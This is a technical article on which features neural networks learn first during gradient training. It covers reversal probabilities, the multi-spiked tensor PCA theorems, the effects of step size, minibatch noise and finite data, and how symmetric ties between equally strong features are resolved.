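*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) reports an experiment on a three-factor diagonal network with eight coefficients, each a product of three weights, trained on three samples. With equal starts, the coefficients emerge in order of their correlation with the target. When the fifth coefficient starts five times larger than the others, it emerges first. If the factor of five applies to each of the three weights, the score s·m(0) rises fivefold, enough to offset any strength ratio up to about 5. In a two-factor network with weights of 10⁻³, the same change would offset a ratio of only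 about 1.3. The experiment confirms that initialization can override the data, but it doesn't measure how large a head start the fifth coefficient needed.

Less is known about deep networks with nonlinear units. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the zero-weight point of such a network as a degenerate saddle, a flat spot that training leaves only after a waiting period. It examines how long the first escape takes and how that time depends on each layer's starting scale. Later drops in the loss are even harder to analyze, and according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has proved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training. The depth-D score is best read as a prediction of which feature the network learns first, and as a weaker guide to the features after it.

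### How often the weaker feature comes first

We can turn the order-p score into a probability if we know how the overlaps vary. Suppose that each feature's overlap is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero, as it is when a random vector points in no particular direction in a space with many dimensions. The ratio of two such numbers, in absolute value, exceeds x with probability 1 − (2/π) arctan(x). Substituting the head start that the weaker feature needs gives

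reversal probability = 1 − (2/π) arctan((s1/s2)^(1/(p−2))).

If p is odd, a feature whose overlap starts negative may not grow at all, and the formula then applies to runs where both overlaps start positive.

| Strength ratio s1/s2 | Reversals, p = 3 | Reversals, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 48% | 49% |
| 2 | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 6% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

At order 3, a feature twice as strong as its rival is still learned second in three runs out of ten. Reducing that rate to 10% requires a strength ratio of about 6.3, and reducing it to 1% requires a ratio of about 64. At order 4, the required ratios are 40 and about 4,050.

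The reversal rate falls slowly as s1/s2 grows because a reversal requires only that the stronger feature's overlap start near zero. At order 3, the probability of this is about 0.64·s2/s1 when s1/s2 is large, so a tenfold increase in the ratio makes reversals only ten times rarer.

Width reduces the risk of reversal because each feature is more likely to start with a large overlap with at least one neuron. The network first learns the feature with the highest score over all neurons. For ten neurons with independent overlaps, numerical integration gives a reversal rate of about 4% at order 3 and a strength ratio of 2, compared with 30% for one neuron.

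### The multi-spiked tensor model

Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in High Dimensions for Multi-Spiked Tensor PCA*, follow the whole race in a statistical model, including what happens after the first feature. A tensor is an array of numbers with p indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2. Each data sample is a random noise tensor plus a signal,

√N · Σ λᵢ vᵢ^⊗p,

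where v₁, …, vᵣ are unknown, mutually perpendicular unit vectors in N dimensions, which they call spikes. The notation vᵢ^⊗p means the tensor made by multiplying p copies of vᵢ together. The number λᵢ is the spike's signal-to-noise ratio and serves as its feature strength.

The learner keeps r perpendicular unit vectors x₁, …, xᵣ, one estimator for each spike, and updates them by stochastic gradient descent with a fresh sample at every step. The model is simpler than a neural network, but Ben Arous and colleagues use it as a benchmark for targets that depend on only a few directions of the input. For such targets, the counterpart of p is the information exponent, the order of the first non-zero term in the target's expansion.

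The analysis tracks the correlation m_ij between spike i and estimator j. At random initialization, m_ij equals γ_ij/√N, where the γ_ij are approximately independent standard Gaussians. Early in training, each correlation grows at a rate proportional to λᵢλⱼ·m_ij^(p−1). This is the growth equation from above with s = λᵢλⱼ. The factor λⱼ appears because the training objective weights each estimator by the strength of the spike meant for it. For p ≥ 3, the first correlation to become large is therefore the one with the largest λᵢλⱼγ_ij^(p−2).

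A procedure called greedy maximum selection predicts the rest. We write the scores in a table with a row for each spike and a column for each estimator. We pick the largest entry, delete its row and column, and repeat until the table is empty. Suppose p = 3, the strengths are λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, and the seed gives γ₁₁ = 0.3, γ₁₂ = 0.9, γ₂₁ = 1.1 and γ₂₂ = 0.8.

| | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 |
|---|---|---|
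| Spike 1 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Spike 2 | 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

The largest score is 2.2, so estimator 1 finds spike 2 first. Deleting that row and column leaves 1.8, and estimator 2 then finds spike 1.

Ben Arous and colleagues call the mechanism behind the deletions sequential elimination. The estimators must stay perpendicular, so once one correlation has grown enough, those that share its spike or its estimator begin to shrink. This happens well before the leading correlation is large. At p = 3 and N = 500, correlations start at about 0.045, and the shrinking begins when the leading one reaches roughly 0.35. A correlation that shares neither index stays close to its starting size, then grows rapidly after the competing correlations have shrunk.

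Recovery is exact when each estimator finds the spike of the same index, and it is recovery of a permutation when the estimators find all the spikes in some other arrangement. A permutation doesn't always mean an order reversal. If γ₁₂ in the example had been 1.3, estimator 2 would have found spike 1 first, with a score of 2.6, and estimator 1 would have found spike 2 afterwards. The final arrangement would have been the same, but the weaker spike would no longer have come first.

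For two spikes with strengths 3 and 1 at p = 3, we can integrate the scores over Gaussian starts in which all four correlations are positive. This gives exact recovery in about 72% of runs and the swapped arrangement in the other 28%. The weaker spike is learned first in about 15% of runs, so judging the learning order by the final arrangement would overcount reversals by nearly a factor of two.

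### What the theorems guarantee for unequal strengths

Theorem 1.3 of the 2024 paper concerns exact recovery for p ≥ 3. It requires every strength to exceed the next one by a factor of at least

(9.57·K·√(ln K))^(p−2),

where 1 − 1/K is the desired probability of success. (The paper writes η for K.) The theorem also requires a small step size and a number of samples well above N^(p−2)·log N, and it counts only starts in which every correlation is positive. With two spikes, about one random start in sixteen meets that last condition.

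For p = 3 and 90% confidence, K is 10 and the required ratio is about 145. The ratio rises to about 2,050 for 99% confidence at p = 3, and to about 21,000 for 90% confidence at p = 4. With four spikes at p = 3 and 90% confidence, each spike would have to be about 145 times stronger than the next, so the strongest would have to be about three million times stronger than the weakest.

Simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues recover the exact order at a ratio of 3 to 1. At that ratio the theorem guarantees a success rate of only about 8%, while the score calculation above gives 72%. The same calculation suggests a ratio of about 9 would be enough for 90%. The factor of 145 is a sufficient condition with a loose constant, so it is a poor guide to how wide a gap a real run needs.

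Another of their simulations shows that moderate gaps can still fail to give exact recovery. With three spikes of strengths 3, 2 and 1 at p = 3, in 500 dimensions and with 3,200 samples, the algorithm recovers a permutation of the spikes. With the same strengths at p = 2, it recovers the exact arrangement using 230 samples. Each result comes from one displayed run, so the simulations don't show how often this difference occurs.

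Theorem 1.5 drops the condition on the strengths. For p ≥ 3 and about the same number of samples, the algorithm recovers the spikes in the arrangement given by greedy maximum selection, with probability tending to 1 as N grows. The seed's effect can therefore be predicted from the starting correlations and the strengths. In a synthetic experiment, where the spikes are known, one can compute the scores before training and check the prediction.

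*Permutation Recovery of Spikes in Noisy High-Dimensional Tensor Estimation* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2025) proves a matching result for gradient descent with vanishing step size on a fixed data set, although the proof needs more samples, above N^(p−1), to recover the later spikes. It also shows that when p is odd, the starting signs can prevent some spikes from being recovered, because negative correlations stay near zero and the selection stops when no positive score remains. The seed then determines which features appear as well as their order.

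Theorem 1.9 covers matrices, where p = 2. If each strength exceeds the next by a fixed proportion, however small, the probability of exact recovery tends to 1 as N grows. The algorithm needs more than about (log N)²·N^((1−λᵣ²/λ₁²)/2) samples, where λᵣ is the weakest strength. For p ≥ 3, a larger N does not reduce the chance of a permutation, because N changes every starting correlation by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking of the scores.

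### Close strengths in the matrix case

Theorem 1.9 holds the gap fixed while N goes to infinity, but an experiment has a fixed N and perhaps a very small gap. In 2024, Ben Arous and colleagues left the case in which the gap shrinks with N to future work. The question was still open in August 2026, when Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo wrote in *Langevin Dynamics for High-Dimensional Optimization* (2026) that neither that paper nor their paper on stochastic gradient descent had explored this regime. The 2026 paper adds continuous random noise to the training dynamics. It again finds that any fixed proportional gap is enough at p = 2. For p ≥ 3, it restates the condition on the strengths with an unspecified constant in place of the 2024 paper's number.

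The growth equation gives a heuristic estimate for the open case. At p = 2 each correlation grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to λᵢλⱼ. Consider estimator 1, whose correlations with spikes 1 and 2 grow at rates in the ratio 1 : (1 − δ). While the faster one climbs from 1/√N to order 1, it gains δ·½ ln N on the slower one in logarithmic terms. The difference between the logarithms of two Gaussian overlaps has a standard deviation of π/2, so the gain matches the random spread at

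critical gap ≈ π/ln N.

At this gap, about 13% of seeds would still favour the weaker spike.

| Relative gap δ | Reversals, N = 500 | Reversals, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 2% |

For a single estimator, the critical gap is about 51% in 500 dimensions and 23% in a million. Both figures are much larger than the few per cent we found for a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, because a single estimator has no other units to average over.

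The estimate ignores sampling noise and treats the two correlations as independent until one of them is large. The second simplification is doubtful when the spikes are nearly equal in strength. Ben Arous and colleagues find that, at p = 2, the leading correlation must reach about √(λ₂/λ₁) before the competing correlations start to shrink. With a 5% gap this threshold is 0.97, so the estimators remain mixtures of the two spikes until the first is almost fully aligned.

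Their 2024 proof outline gives some support for the 1/ln N scaling. It describes a lower limit on log N that involves the inverse of the gap, and explains that this makes close strengths sensitive to the finite size of the problem. But the condition printed in the theorem is log N ≳ 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the smallest proportional gap. Since 1/(1 + κ) stays bounded as the gap closes, the condition doesn't fit the description, and the scaling remains a heuristic.

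## Adding step size, minibatch noise and finite data

The gap estimates so far assume very small steps, exact gradients and true feature strengths. Below we estimate how much finite steps, minibatch noise and a finite data set each add to the critical gap, mostly for a two-layer linear network. We derived these estimates ourselves, except where we name a source.

### Finite steps

With step size η, each training step multiplies a small weight by 1 + ηs, so the weight's logarithm grows by ln(1 + ηs) per step instead of ηs. The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so the stronger feature gains a little less from its extra strength. For two close features, the gap that enters the reversal condition becomes

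effective gap ≈ δ · ηs / ((1 + ηs) · ln(1 + ηs)).

| ηs | Effective gap as a share of δ | Critical gap, 100 hidden units, ε = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 4.0% |

The table stops at ηs = 1 because a mode cannot settle at a larger step size. Near the end of training, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2ηs, so above ηs = 1 each step overshoots by more than the last.

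A large step narrows the gap but cannot reverse it, because 1 + ηs is larger for the stronger feature at any η. It also makes time coarser, so both features can cross a threshold on the same step. With strengths of 1.00 and 0.95, equal starts of 10⁻³ and η = 1, both pass their halfway mark on the fifth step, and the run has no learning order at that threshold.

### Minibatch noise that shrinks with the weights

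Suppose each step uses a fresh batch of b examples, which gives an estimate ŝ of a feature's strength. Across batches, ŝ has mean s and standard deviation σ. In a two-layer network, each layer's gradient scales with the other layer's weights, so the gradient noise is multiplicative, meaning it shrinks with the weights just as the signal does. A step changes a balanced weight m to m(1 + ηŝ), so ln m follows a random walk with an upward drift.

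Write L for ln(s/ε), the log growth that the learned strength needs. The critical gap then follows in four steps:

1. The weight is the square root of the learned strength, so its logarithm must grow by L/2, which takes about L/(2ηs) steps.
2. Each step adds a random amount of size ησ to ln m. Over all the steps, these amounts add up to a spread of σ√(ηL/(2s)) in ln m, and twice that in the logarithm of the learned strength.
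3. If the two features' random parts are independent, as they are for Gaussian inputs, their difference has a spread √2 times larger, or 2σ√(ηL/s).
4. The stronger feature's expected lead is δL. Setting the lead equal to the spread gives

critical gap ≈ 2(σ/s) · √(ηs/L).

For σ = s and ηs = 0.01, this is 7.6% at ε = 10⁻³ and 5.4% at ε = 10⁻⁶.

σ depends on the batch size b. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives the noise along each mode for Gaussian inputs and aligned, balanced weights. Near zero weights, its two-layer formula corresponds to σ² = (2s² + q²)/b, where q² is the variance of the label noise. The variance of the random walk therefore depends on η and b only through η/b, so doubling both leaves the critical gap unchanged.

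The table uses clean labels, ηs = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻³. The last column combines the batch noise with the 2.9% from the starting weights of 100 hidden units. The two sources are independent, so their squares add.

| Batch size | σ/s | Critical gap, batch noise only | Critical gap, both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 10.8% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 128 | 0.125 | 1.0% | 3.0% |

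Extra width averages out the randomness of the starting weights but doesn't reduce batch noise, because every hidden unit gets its gradient from the same batch. With batches of 32 and the settings above, batch noise matters more than the starting weights once the network has more than about 230 hidden units. With batches of two, the threshold is about 14. Smaller starting weights also help less against batch noise, because the critical gap from batch noise falls as 1/√L, while the critical gap from the starting weights falls as 1/L.

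Training on a minibatch also mixes features, because inputs that are uncorrelated overall are slightly correlated within a batch. In a wide network, the weight vectors of two features are nearly at right angles, so this mixing changes their magnitudes only slightly, and the estimate leaves it out.

Published simulations agree with this picture for well-separated features. The same 2026 paper reports that stochastic gradient descent learns the modes in descending order of strength, as full gradient descent does, but more slowly. Its default task has strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, a step size of 0.005 and batches of one example. For a two-layer network with those settings, the formula above gives a critical gap of about 8%. The smallest gap in the task is 30%, so the preserved order says little about near ties. (The paper also gives a formula for the average drift that noise adds to each mode.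 In its printed form, this drift does not vanish at zero weights in a two-layer network, although the noise itself does. Our estimate does not use it.)

Multiplicative noise slows growth as well as randomizing it. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, expand the average log growth per step to second order. In our notation it is

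ηs − ½η²(s² + σ²).

If this is negative, a typical run shrinks back towards zero weights, and the network never learns the feature even though the average gradient points towards learning it. At ηs = 0.01, this happens when σ exceeds about 14s, which noisy labels and small batches can produce for a weak feature. The same term slows the noisier of two equally strong features in every run. But to cancel a 5% gap at ηs = 0.01, their σ² values would have to differ by 10s², and noise that large would by itself raise the critical gap to at least 17%.

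### Noise that remains at zero

A saddle is a point where the average gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. Ziyin and colleagues divide neural network saddles into two types. Gradient noise persists at a type-I saddle, while at a type-II saddle it vanishes along the directions that lead away. In their experiment with a nonlinear network, every run started to leave a type-I saddle immediately, while runs near a type-II saddle started to leave only well into training.

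The zero-weight point of a two-layer linear network is a type-II saddle, even when the labels are noisy. Additive noise, which does not depend on the size of the weights, appears in other settings. In the spiked tensor model of Ben Arous and colleagues, each sample's noise tensor moves the estimators even when they have no correlation with any spike. Langevin dynamics deliberately adds noise to the weights.

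For a single weight x with additive noise, a training step is

x → (1 + ηs)x + ηζ,

where ζ is random with mean zero and standard deviation σ, now measured in units of the gradient. A push received early grows along with the weight for the rest of the exponential phase, while a late push hardly grows at all. If we divide out the growth, the final weight is the same as if training had been noise-free from a shifted starting weight. The shift has variance

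η²σ² / ((1 + ηs)² − 1) ≈ ησ²/(2s).

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) proves the corresponding exact formula for the average squared weight after any number of steps.

Comparing the size of this shift, σ√(η/(2s)), with the typical starting weight shows which one sets the order. For s = σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the shift is about 0.07. A learned strength of 10⁻³ corresponds to a starting weight of 0.032, so the batches matter more than the starting weights. The starting weights would matter more only if the step size were below 0.002.

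Making the starting weights smaller stops reducing the critical gap once they are below the size of the shift. If a single weight carries each feature and grows to about 1, the critical gap is then about π/ln(2s/(ησ²)), which is 59% for η = 0.01 and still 32% for η = 0.0001.

We can check this comparison against the theorems of Ben Arous and colleagues. Their updates multiply the gradient by η/N, and starting correlations are about 1/√N. For matrices (p = 2), our formula gives a shift smaller than the starting correlation when η is well below √N. Their theorem for equal strengths has the same condition, apart from a factor of (log N)². For p ≥ 3, we add up the noise over the waiting time and find that η must be well below N^(−(p−3)/2), which again matches their condition up to a logarithm. Their result that strengths and starting correlations determine the order therefore requires a step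 size small enough to keep the noise below the starting correlations. In their p = 2 simulation, with N = 500 and η/N = 0.002, the shift is about 15% of a typical starting correlation, so the starting weights mattered more than the noise.

The shift formula assumes that no single batch dominates the sum. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* notes that under heavy-tailed noise, where very large pushes are rare but not negligible, a run may leave a saddle in a single jump. One unusual batch could then determine which feature the network learns first, regardless of the gap.

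### What is proved about leaving a saddle

Most of the rigorous work covers additive noise. *Noisy heteroclinic networks* (Bakhtin, 2007) studies smooth dynamics with several saddles connected by paths, and adds small random noise that acts in every direction at every point. With time measured in units of ln(1/noise size), as the noise goes to zero the process spends all its time at the saddles and jumps between them along the connecting paths. The same logarithm appears in our additive estimate, where a weight has to grow from the size of the noise to its final size. *Online ICA* (2018) finds the same behaviour for stochastic gradient descent on a tensor problem. Near one unstable point, the position is approximately a normal random variable that grows exponentially.

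These results support the additive estimate only in the limit of small noise or small steps. There, the stronger feature's lead, δ · ln(1/noise size), grows without bound, so our estimate predicts that any fixed gap is enough to determine the learning order. We can't use this limit to get the odds that the stronger feature is learned first with a 5% gap and a step size of 0.01.

Results for additive noise do not carry over to minibatch noise at the zero-weight point of a two-layer linear network. *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (2018) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient steps can replace deliberately added noise in escaping saddles, but it assumes that the noisy gradient keeps a minimum average squared size along the downhill direction. This assumption fails at zero weights, where the gradient is exactly zero for every batch.

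For this case, Ziyin and colleagues prove that if the noise acts along a single direction, the weights converge to the saddle exactly when the average log growth is negative. Their theorem determines whether a run leaves the saddle, but not which of two growing directions gets ahead. The random-walk estimate gives a heuristic answer to that second question.

### The sample's own strengths

For Gaussian inputs and clean labels, a feature's strength in a sample of M examples differs from its true strength s by about s√(2/M). The measured relative gap between two features of nearly equal strength has a random error of about 2/√M. Label noise increases this error.

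Sampling also mixes features of similar strength. If two features have equal strength in the population, the sample's two modes point in random directions within the plane spanned by those features, and the modes' strengths differ by about 2.5/√M on average.

| Examples M | Typical error in the gap | Samples that reverse a 5% gap | Average gap created from an exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 21% | 7.9% |
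| 10,000 | 2.0% | under 1% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | effectively none | 0.8% |

So a data set can fix the learning order of two modes that are tied in the population. An average sample of 1,000 examples turns a tie into a gap of 7.9%. That is well above the 2.9% critical gap from the starting weights of 100 hidden units, so most initializations learn the same mode first. Another sample of 1,000 could favor the other mode, and most initializations would then learn that one first. The gap created by sampling equals the critical gap at about 7,500 examples. With many more examples, the starting weights mostly determine the order of a tied pair.

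Sample variances spread more widely when more features are tied. *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) uses a standard result on random matrices. If D directions all have true variance v, their variances in a sample of N examples spread between v(1 − √(D/N))² and v(1 + √(D/N))². For 100 tied directions and 10,000 examples, the range is 0.81v to 1.21v.

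In the random-walk estimate, the minibatch errors add up to the sampling error in the feature's strength, measured on all the examples used so far. For example, at ηs = 0.01, ε = 10⁻³ and batches of 32, the network uses about 11,000 examples before the feature emerges. The sampling error for that many examples is 1.9%, the same as the batch-noise entry for this batch size.

When training goes through a fixed data set repeatedly and each pass uses every example once in shuffled order, the batch errors nearly cancel by the end of each pass, but the sampling error of the data set remains. If learning takes many passes, the batch order therefore has little influence on which of two features the network learns first, at least in this model, where features do not mix. If batches draw examples with replacement, the batch errors don't cancel and add to the sampling error.

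Vastola and Rajan separate the effects of initialization from those of finite data in a simpler model. They train a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, using a single weight matrix and full-batch gradient descent. Several directions in their data have equal variance, so any rotation of those directions leaves the ideal matrix unchanged. The symmetry error measures how much the learned matrix changes under such rotations. It splits into three parts, which come from the random starting matrix, noise in the training targets, and differences between the sample's variances and the true ones.

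With unlimited data, only the starting matrix contributes, and its contribution decays exponentially during training. With finite data, more examples than dimensions and no weight penalty, only the target noise still contributes after long training. Its contribution is proportional to D/(N − D) when all directions are tied, so it falls ninefold between N = 2D and N = 10D. With fewer examples than dimensions, all three parts persist, and the starting matrix has a permanent effect because the data contain no information about some directions.

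These results concern the final matrix, not the learning order. The model has one layer, so its weights have no exponential phase in which a small head start could grow. In a two-layer linear network with enough data, the starting weights also don't affect the final learned strengths, but they do influence which feature is learned first. Comparing fully trained networks can therefore reveal differences between data samples, but the effect of the starting weights on the order can only be measured during training.

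## Checking what an exact tie leaves to chance

Sampling usually breaks a tie that exists in the population, but some training sets keep an exact one. An experimenter may build the data by hand, like the set of canary, salmon, oak and rose, or train on every possible input of a symmetric task. The features then have equal strength, so only the starting weights and the batches can determine which one the network learns first.

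### Why each tied feature comes first equally often

Suppose two features have equal strength and some rearrangement of the weights exchanges them, so that the network carries each feature as strongly as it carried the other before, with the same training error. A simple example is a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own pair of weights. If two uncorrelated inputs are equally related to the target, swapping their weight pairs exchanges the features.

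The result then takes four steps:

1. The error is the same at any set of weights and at its rearranged copy. If the rearrangement preserves distances between sets of weights, as swaps and rotations do, the gradient at the copy is the rearranged gradient. A run that starts from the copy therefore remains the rearranged copy of the original run at every step.
2. Every start from which feature 1 comes first has a mirror-image start from which feature 2 comes first.
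3. If mirror-image starts are equally likely, features 1 and 2 come first equally often.
4. If exchanges of this kind connect n features, their n probabilities are equal and sum to 1, so each feature comes first with probability 1/n.

If the symmetry allows every permutation of the features, then by the same reasoning all n! learning orders are equally likely. A weaker symmetry might only cycle three features, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Each still comes first in a third of runs, but the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 need not be equally common. Modular addition, the subject of the next section, also has a symmetry that exchanges its features.

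The argument rests on four assumptions, and each can fail:

- The tie has to exist in the training set. If sampling has broken it, most starting weights can favour the same mode, and the even odds return only if each run also draws a new sample.
- The training rule has to treat exchanged weights alike. Take two equally strong features, one carried by a single input and one spread evenly over four inputs. Gradient descent treats them alike in a fully connected network, because a rotation of the inputs exchanges them. Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, which moves the first layer twice as far along the four-input feature and gives it a head start in every run.
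- Mirror-image starts have to be equally likely. Suppose a single hidden unit carries each feature, and the starting weights for feature 1 have twice the standard deviation of those for feature 2. Feature 1 then comes first in about 70% of runs.
- Exactly one feature has to come first. In the spiked tensor model of Ben Arous and colleagues, negative starting correlations never grow at p = 3. With two spikes, all four correlations start negative in one run out of sixteen, and that run recovers neither spike. Each spike comes first in 47% of runs instead of 50%.

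A start can also be its own mirror image, with exactly the same weights for both features. By step 1, the weights keep that symmetry for the whole run, so the two learned strengths stay equal. Only noise can separate them. In a two-layer linear network, noise has little effect because two tied features grow at the same relative rate, so their strengths keep the ratio they started with. A difference of one part in a million at the start separates their learning times by only 5 × 10⁻⁷τ.

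### Rotational ties

The 1/n result assumes that each tied feature is uniquely defined. This assumption fails for two modes with equal singular values in a fully connected linear network, because any rotation of the two modes within the subspace they span gives an equally valid singular value decomposition of the data.

The canary data contain such a tie, between the canary–salmon mode and the oak–rose mode. An equal mixture of these modes is exactly as strong as either one, and it separates canary and oak from salmon and rose. A network can learn this grouping first, although nobody would list it as a feature of the data.

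The smallest case is a two-layer network with two inputs and two outputs whose target is the 2×2 identity matrix, so each output should equal the matching input. Write A for the learned matrix, the product of the two layers. From a small random start the layers soon match, in the sense that W1 ≈ W2ᵀ, and from then on

τ dA/dt = 2A(I − A).

A and I − A have the same eigenvectors, so the eigenvectors of A don't change during training. Each eigenvalue follows the S-curve of a mode with strength 1, and the one that starts larger rises first. The random start therefore fixes two perpendicular directions for the whole run and determines which is learned first. The starting matrix is A(0) = ¼(W1 + W2ᵀ)ᵀ(W1 + W2ᵀ), the matrix version of the initial overlap.

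The three starts below are rotations of one another, so Gaussian starting weights produce them with equal probability. All three have eigenvalues of 0.0013 and 0.0007.

| Starting matrix A(0), in units of 10⁻³ | Learned first, at 3.32τ | Learned second, at 3.63τ |
|---|---|---|
| diagonal 1.3 and 0.7, off-diagonal 0 | input 1 | input 2 |
| diagonal 1 and 1, off-diagonal 0.3 | sum of the inputs | difference of the inputs |
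| diagonal 1 and 1, off-diagonal −0.3 | difference of the inputs | sum of the inputs |

In the second row, the separate curves for input 1 and input 2 are identical. The only sign of an order is the off-diagonal entry of A, which rises to about 0.08 and falls back to zero. Plotting the sum and the difference of the inputs shows a clear order in the same run. Which feature came first therefore depends here on the directions the experimenter chose to plot.

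A wide network also brings the two rises close together. For n hidden units with Gaussian starting weights, the time between the two halfway points is at least x with probability

1 / cosh(x/τ)^(n−1).

We derived this formula from the known eigenvalue distribution of random 2×2 matrices. Each rise takes about 2.2τ, so a delay at least that long gives two clearly separate drops in the error.

| Hidden units | Median delay between the two directions | Seeds with two separate drops |
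|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32τ | 22% |
| 3 | 0.88τ | 5% |
| 10 | 0.40τ | about one in a million |
| 100 | 0.12τ | effectively none |
| 1,000 | 0.04τ | effectively none |

Smaller starting weights do not separate the drops in error, because they shrink both eigenvalues by the same factor. With 100 hidden units the error curve shows a single drop, so the useful thing to report is when the network learned the tied subspace, at about 3.5τ.

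For the matrix case of the spiked model (p = 2), Ben Arous and colleagues prove a result of the same form. When all the strengths are equal, rotating the estimators leaves the training objective unchanged, so they ask only whether the estimators recover the subspace that the spikes span. They follow the matrix G = MMᵀ, where M holds the correlations between spikes and estimators. Apart from noise, G obeys

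dG/dt = λ²G(I − G),

which is the equation for A with a different time unit. The eigenvalues of G start near 1/N. Theorem 1.11 states that they all reach 1, with probability tending to 1 as N grows, if the algorithm uses well over (log N)³ samples and a step size well below √N/(log N)².

In their simulation without noise, the individual correlations grow at such similar speeds that none eliminates the others, but the eigenvalues rise steadily and keep their initial order. With two spikes, M starts as a 2×2 random matrix, so the table's row for two hidden units applies. The median delay between the eigenvalues is 60% of the time each takes to rise from 10% to 90%.

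Theorem 1.11 does not constrain where in the subspace each estimator ends. If the noise is Gaussian, no direction in the subspace is special, and with two spikes the first estimator ends at a uniformly random angle in their plane. It lands within 10° of a spike, or of a spike's negative, in 22% of runs, so comparing single estimators with single spikes would make a successful run look like a failure. Ben Arous and colleagues extend subspace recovery to Langevin dynamics, where the number of samples can be any fixed positive power of N.

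An experimenter can turn a rotational tie into an ordered list without intending to. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied early stretches of training in which a temporary disturbance has lasting effects. They trained deep linear networks with full-batch gradient descent on a task with equal singular values, and aligned the starting weights with the data's singular vectors. From this symmetric start, the tied modes would have followed identical curves without noise. They added a little Gaussian noise to the diagonal starting entries "so that equivalent singular values were learned at slightly different times".

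The noise separated the curves, but the choice of singular vectors had already determined which direction each curve tracked. When singular values are equal, software returns one pair of directions out of infinitely many, and a network initialized in alignment with that pair learns only those directions. A plot from such an experiment shows the tied modes rising one after another, but another software library could have produced different modes. This does not affect the main results of Kleinman and colleagues, which concern how two parallel pathways share each mode.

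### Discrete ties

From order 3 upward, equally strong features can be distinguished from one another. An estimator in the plane of two equally strong spikes, at an angle φ from one of them, picks up a signal proportional to cos^p φ + sin^p φ, where p is the order. For p = 2 this sum is 1 at every angle, so the tie is rotational. For p = 3 it is 1 at either spike but only 0.71 halfway between them, and for p = 4 the halfway value is 0.5. Mixtures give a weaker signal than either spike, so training ends at individual spikes.

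The speed of growth has the same effect. When two spikes are tied, the ratio of the estimator's correlations with them stays fixed at p = 2, but at p ≥ 3 the larger correlation grows relative to the smaller. An estimator that starts with exactly equal correlations climbs to the point halfway between the spikes and, without noise, stays there. That point is a saddle, so any batch noise tips the estimator towards one spike or the other.

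The permutation theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues for p ≥ 3 sets no condition on the strengths, so it covers exact ties. When the strengths are equal, greedy maximum selection ranks the starting correlations by size. In their noise-free simulation with four spikes of strength 1 at p = 3, for example, the correlations become large one at a time, in the order set by their starting values.

The theorem holds in the limit of large N, but the symmetry argument gives the odds at any N. With four equal spikes and positive starting correlations, each spike comes first in a quarter of runs. All 24 ways of matching spikes to estimators are equally likely, so exact recovery happens in about 4% of runs. With two equal spikes, it happens in half of runs, compared with the 72% estimated earlier for strengths of 3 and 1.

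At order 3, two exactly tied features can appear clearly ranked, just as two nearly tied ones can. If separate neurons carry two equally strong features, and the neurons' starting overlaps with those features are independent Gaussian numbers, then in half of all runs the second feature takes at least 2.4 times as long to emerge as the first.

Even with odds of 1/n, the winner may not be predictable from the starting weights. According to Ben Arous and colleagues, the random motion added by Langevin dynamics is about as large as the correlations near the start, and they cannot guarantee that the starting order survives unless the strengths are well separated. The random motion favours no spike, so the odds stay even, but two runs with the same starting weights and different noise can learn the tied spikes in different orders.

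Diagonal linear networks have discrete ties even at order 2. Each weight pair belongs to a single input, so the network cannot rotate one input into another, and which input came first is well defined. The two can still be learned at nearly the same time, because a two-layer diagonal network grows tied coefficients at the same relative rate. With Gaussian starting weights, the median delay between two tied coefficients is 0.88τ, less than half the time each takes to rise, so the drops are not clearly separate.

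### What "general position" excludes

Proofs about diagonal networks usually assume that the inputs are in general position, which excludes something narrower than ties. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the full sequence of plateaus and drops for a two-layer diagonal network in the limit of vanishing starting weights, and it assumes only that the data are in general position.

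*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) states the condition in full. Write each of the d features as a column that lists its values on the n training examples. Choose any r of these columns, with r no larger than n or d, and give each a plus or minus sign. Their affine span must not contain any other column or its negative. The affine span of one point is the point itself, that of two points is the line through them, and that of three is a plane. The condition therefore excludes the following:

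- a feature that duplicates another, or is its exact negative (r = 1);
- a feature that is the average of two others, or lies anywhere else on the line through them (r = 2);
- a feature in the plane of three others, and so on for larger r.

Data from a continuous distribution satisfy the condition with probability 1, but features that take only the values 1 and −1 can violate it. With four examples, the column (1, 1, −1, −1) equals (1, 1, 1, −1) + (1, 1, −1, 1) − (1, 1, 1, 1), so it lies in the plane through those three.

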